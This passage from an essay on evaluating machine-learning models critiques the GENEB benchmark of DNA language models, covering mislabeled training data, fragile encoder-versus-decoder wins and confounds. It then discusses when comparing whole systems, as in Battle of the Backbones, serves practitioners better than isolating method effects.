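GENEB mislabels the training data of two models in what looks like its strongest result, the encoders' six wins out of six. It lists every model in these pairs as trained on many species. *GENA-LM* (Fishman, Kuratov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the large GENA-LM encoder was trained on human DNA only, although its tokenizer was built from several species. The model's page, AIRI's *GENA-LM (gena-lm-bert-large-t2t)*, also describes human training data. *DNAGPT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) likewise lists only human genomes for DNAGPT-H, which GENEB calls DNA-GPT-0.1B-H.

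| Encoder (training data) | Decoder (training data) | Encoder's lead |
|---|---|---|
| GENA-LM-Large (human) | GenomeOcean-500M (many species) | 0.002 |
| GENA-LM-Large (human) | Omni-DNA-300M (many species) | 0.014 |
| GENA-LM-Large (human) | OmniNA-220M (many species) | 0.127 |
| NT-2.5B-MS (many species) | DNA-GPT-3B-M (many species) | 0.031 |
| NT-v2-100M-MS (many species) | DNA-GPT-0.1B-H (human) | 0.040 |
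| Genomics-FM (many species) | DNA-GPT-0.1B-H (human) | 0.047 |

Only one of the six pairs has the same type of training data on both sides. If multi-species data helps a little, the mismatch favored the decoder in the GENA-LM pairs, which makes the encoder's wins there more convincing. The mismatch favored the encoder in the bottom two pairs, and data could explain its leads there, which are larger than the average data effect of 0.018 but smaller than the largest, 0.071.

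The smallest lead is also fragile. To check their procedure, Ledneva and colleagues tested 11 of the models on 13 tasks, one from each category. On these tasks the decoder, GenomeOcean-500M, scored 0.536 and the encoder, GENA-LM-Large, scored 0.530. A slightly different benchmark could have given encoders five wins out of six. The pairs still agree with the controlled experiments on text, where encoders usually led after equal pretraining, but they add less to that evidence than six wins out of six would suggest.

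A uniform test can favor some models, much as a shared training recipe can favor one architecture. In the same check, the researchers varied how strongly the classifier penalizes large weights. LucaOne's average score ranged from 0.415 to 0.614, while GenomeOcean-500M's moved by only 0.014. By contrast, replacing logistic regression with a small neural network left the ranking almost unchanged.

Probing may also rank models differently from fine-tuning, which is how many people would use them. *Nucleotide Transformer* reports that its fine-tuned models outperformed its probed ones. Ledneva and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning would change their ranking.

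They also name the differences that remain even when the labels are right:

| Comparison | Remaining confounds |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Size, training length, exact mix of data, training objective, depth relative to width |
| Training data | Amount and diversity of data, training length, learning-rate schedule |
| Tokenization | Size, vocabulary size, each model's own training regime |

For this reason they describe a result as "consistent with" an effect of the factor that varies, and not as caused by it.

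They draw no conclusion about training data for three groups of models. The models trained on plant genomes have architectures and sizes with no counterpart among the others. Enformer and SPACE are the only models trained on measurements of gene regulation in humans and mice, and also the only ones that combine convolutional layers with a Transformer. Evo-1 is the only model trained on prokaryotes (organisms without cell nuclei, such as bacteria) and the only one with an architecture called StripedHyena. Training data and architecture are therefore perfectly collinear in these groups, as in the metric-learning table. Despite its 7 billion parameters, Evo-1 ranks among the weakest models in several categories. These low scores are not evidence against StripedHyena, because 12 of the 13 categories concern eukaryotes.

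### When to compare whole systems

Some of these unexplained scores are useful anyway. Enformer scored 0.698 at predicting where certain regulatory proteins bind to DNA, and the next best model scored 0.647. GENEB doesn't show whether Enformer's architecture or its data explains the higher score. A laboratory that wants to predict binding sites can still choose Enformer, because it would get the benefit of both.

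In *Battle of the Backbones*, Goldblum, Souri and colleagues (2023) made the general case for this kind of comparison. They tested publicly available image encoders on classification, object detection, image retrieval and unfamiliar kinds of images, in more than 1,500 training runs. The encoders differed in architecture, training method, data and how thoroughly their developers had tuned them. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that a precise like-for-like comparison was infeasible, but call the comparison of existing models "the relevant one for practitioners", who choose from the same models.

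They did control the evaluation by giving every encoder an equally large hyperparameter search on each new task. They also left out very large models and very long training because many users could not afford them. Whole systems may differ in any way their developers chose, but people comparing them should still test them all the same way, without copying scores from different papers or tuning only the system they favor.

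The study also shows how the two questions can have opposite answers. The best encoders overall included two trained on labelled images, while self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels, generally did worse. But the encoders trained with labels had often been given larger datasets. When Goldblum and colleagues compared encoders with the same architecture and similar amounts of data, the self-supervised ones did better. In 2023, a user therefore had good reason to download an encoder trained with labels, while a researcher had good reason to try self-supervised training on more data. The sentence-embedding results for encoders and decoders had the same pattern.

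Rankings of systems carry over to new tasks better in some fields than in others. Goldblum and colleagues found that image encoders that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the others. In GENEB, the most successful model came first on only 20 of the 100 tasks, and the best model changed in 8 of the 13 categories when the classifier had only ten labelled examples per class. A user choosing a DNA model should therefore check the results for the relevant category rather than the overall average.

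### Which decisions need the method effect

Whether someone needs the method effect depends mainly on what they can change.

| Decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Which released model to install unchanged | The system's score on the intended task, with its cost |
| Which agent to buy | The system's score with the scaffold that comes with it |
| Whether to add a new layer or loss to an existing system | The method effect in that system |
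| Which architecture to pretrain from scratch | The method effect at the planned size, data and budget |
| Whether to spend money on better data or a new architecture | The effects of both, and their interaction |
| Which idea to develop further | The method effect in several setups |

Some decisions fall between these. A company that plans to fine-tune a released model can treat its pretraining as fixed, but not the later steps. It would want to know how each candidate scores after fine-tuning, since the comparison of encoder-decoders and decoders had a different result at that stage. It might also want to know the effect of a change it could make itself. For example, letting a decoder read its input in both directions added 4.8 points at 8 billion parameters.

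A system's score also loses its value sooner than the measured effect of a method. Once somebody releases a better encoder, the top system in the 2023 ranking is no longer the best one to install. The method's measured effect can remain useful if the method also works on the new encoder, but someone has to test that.
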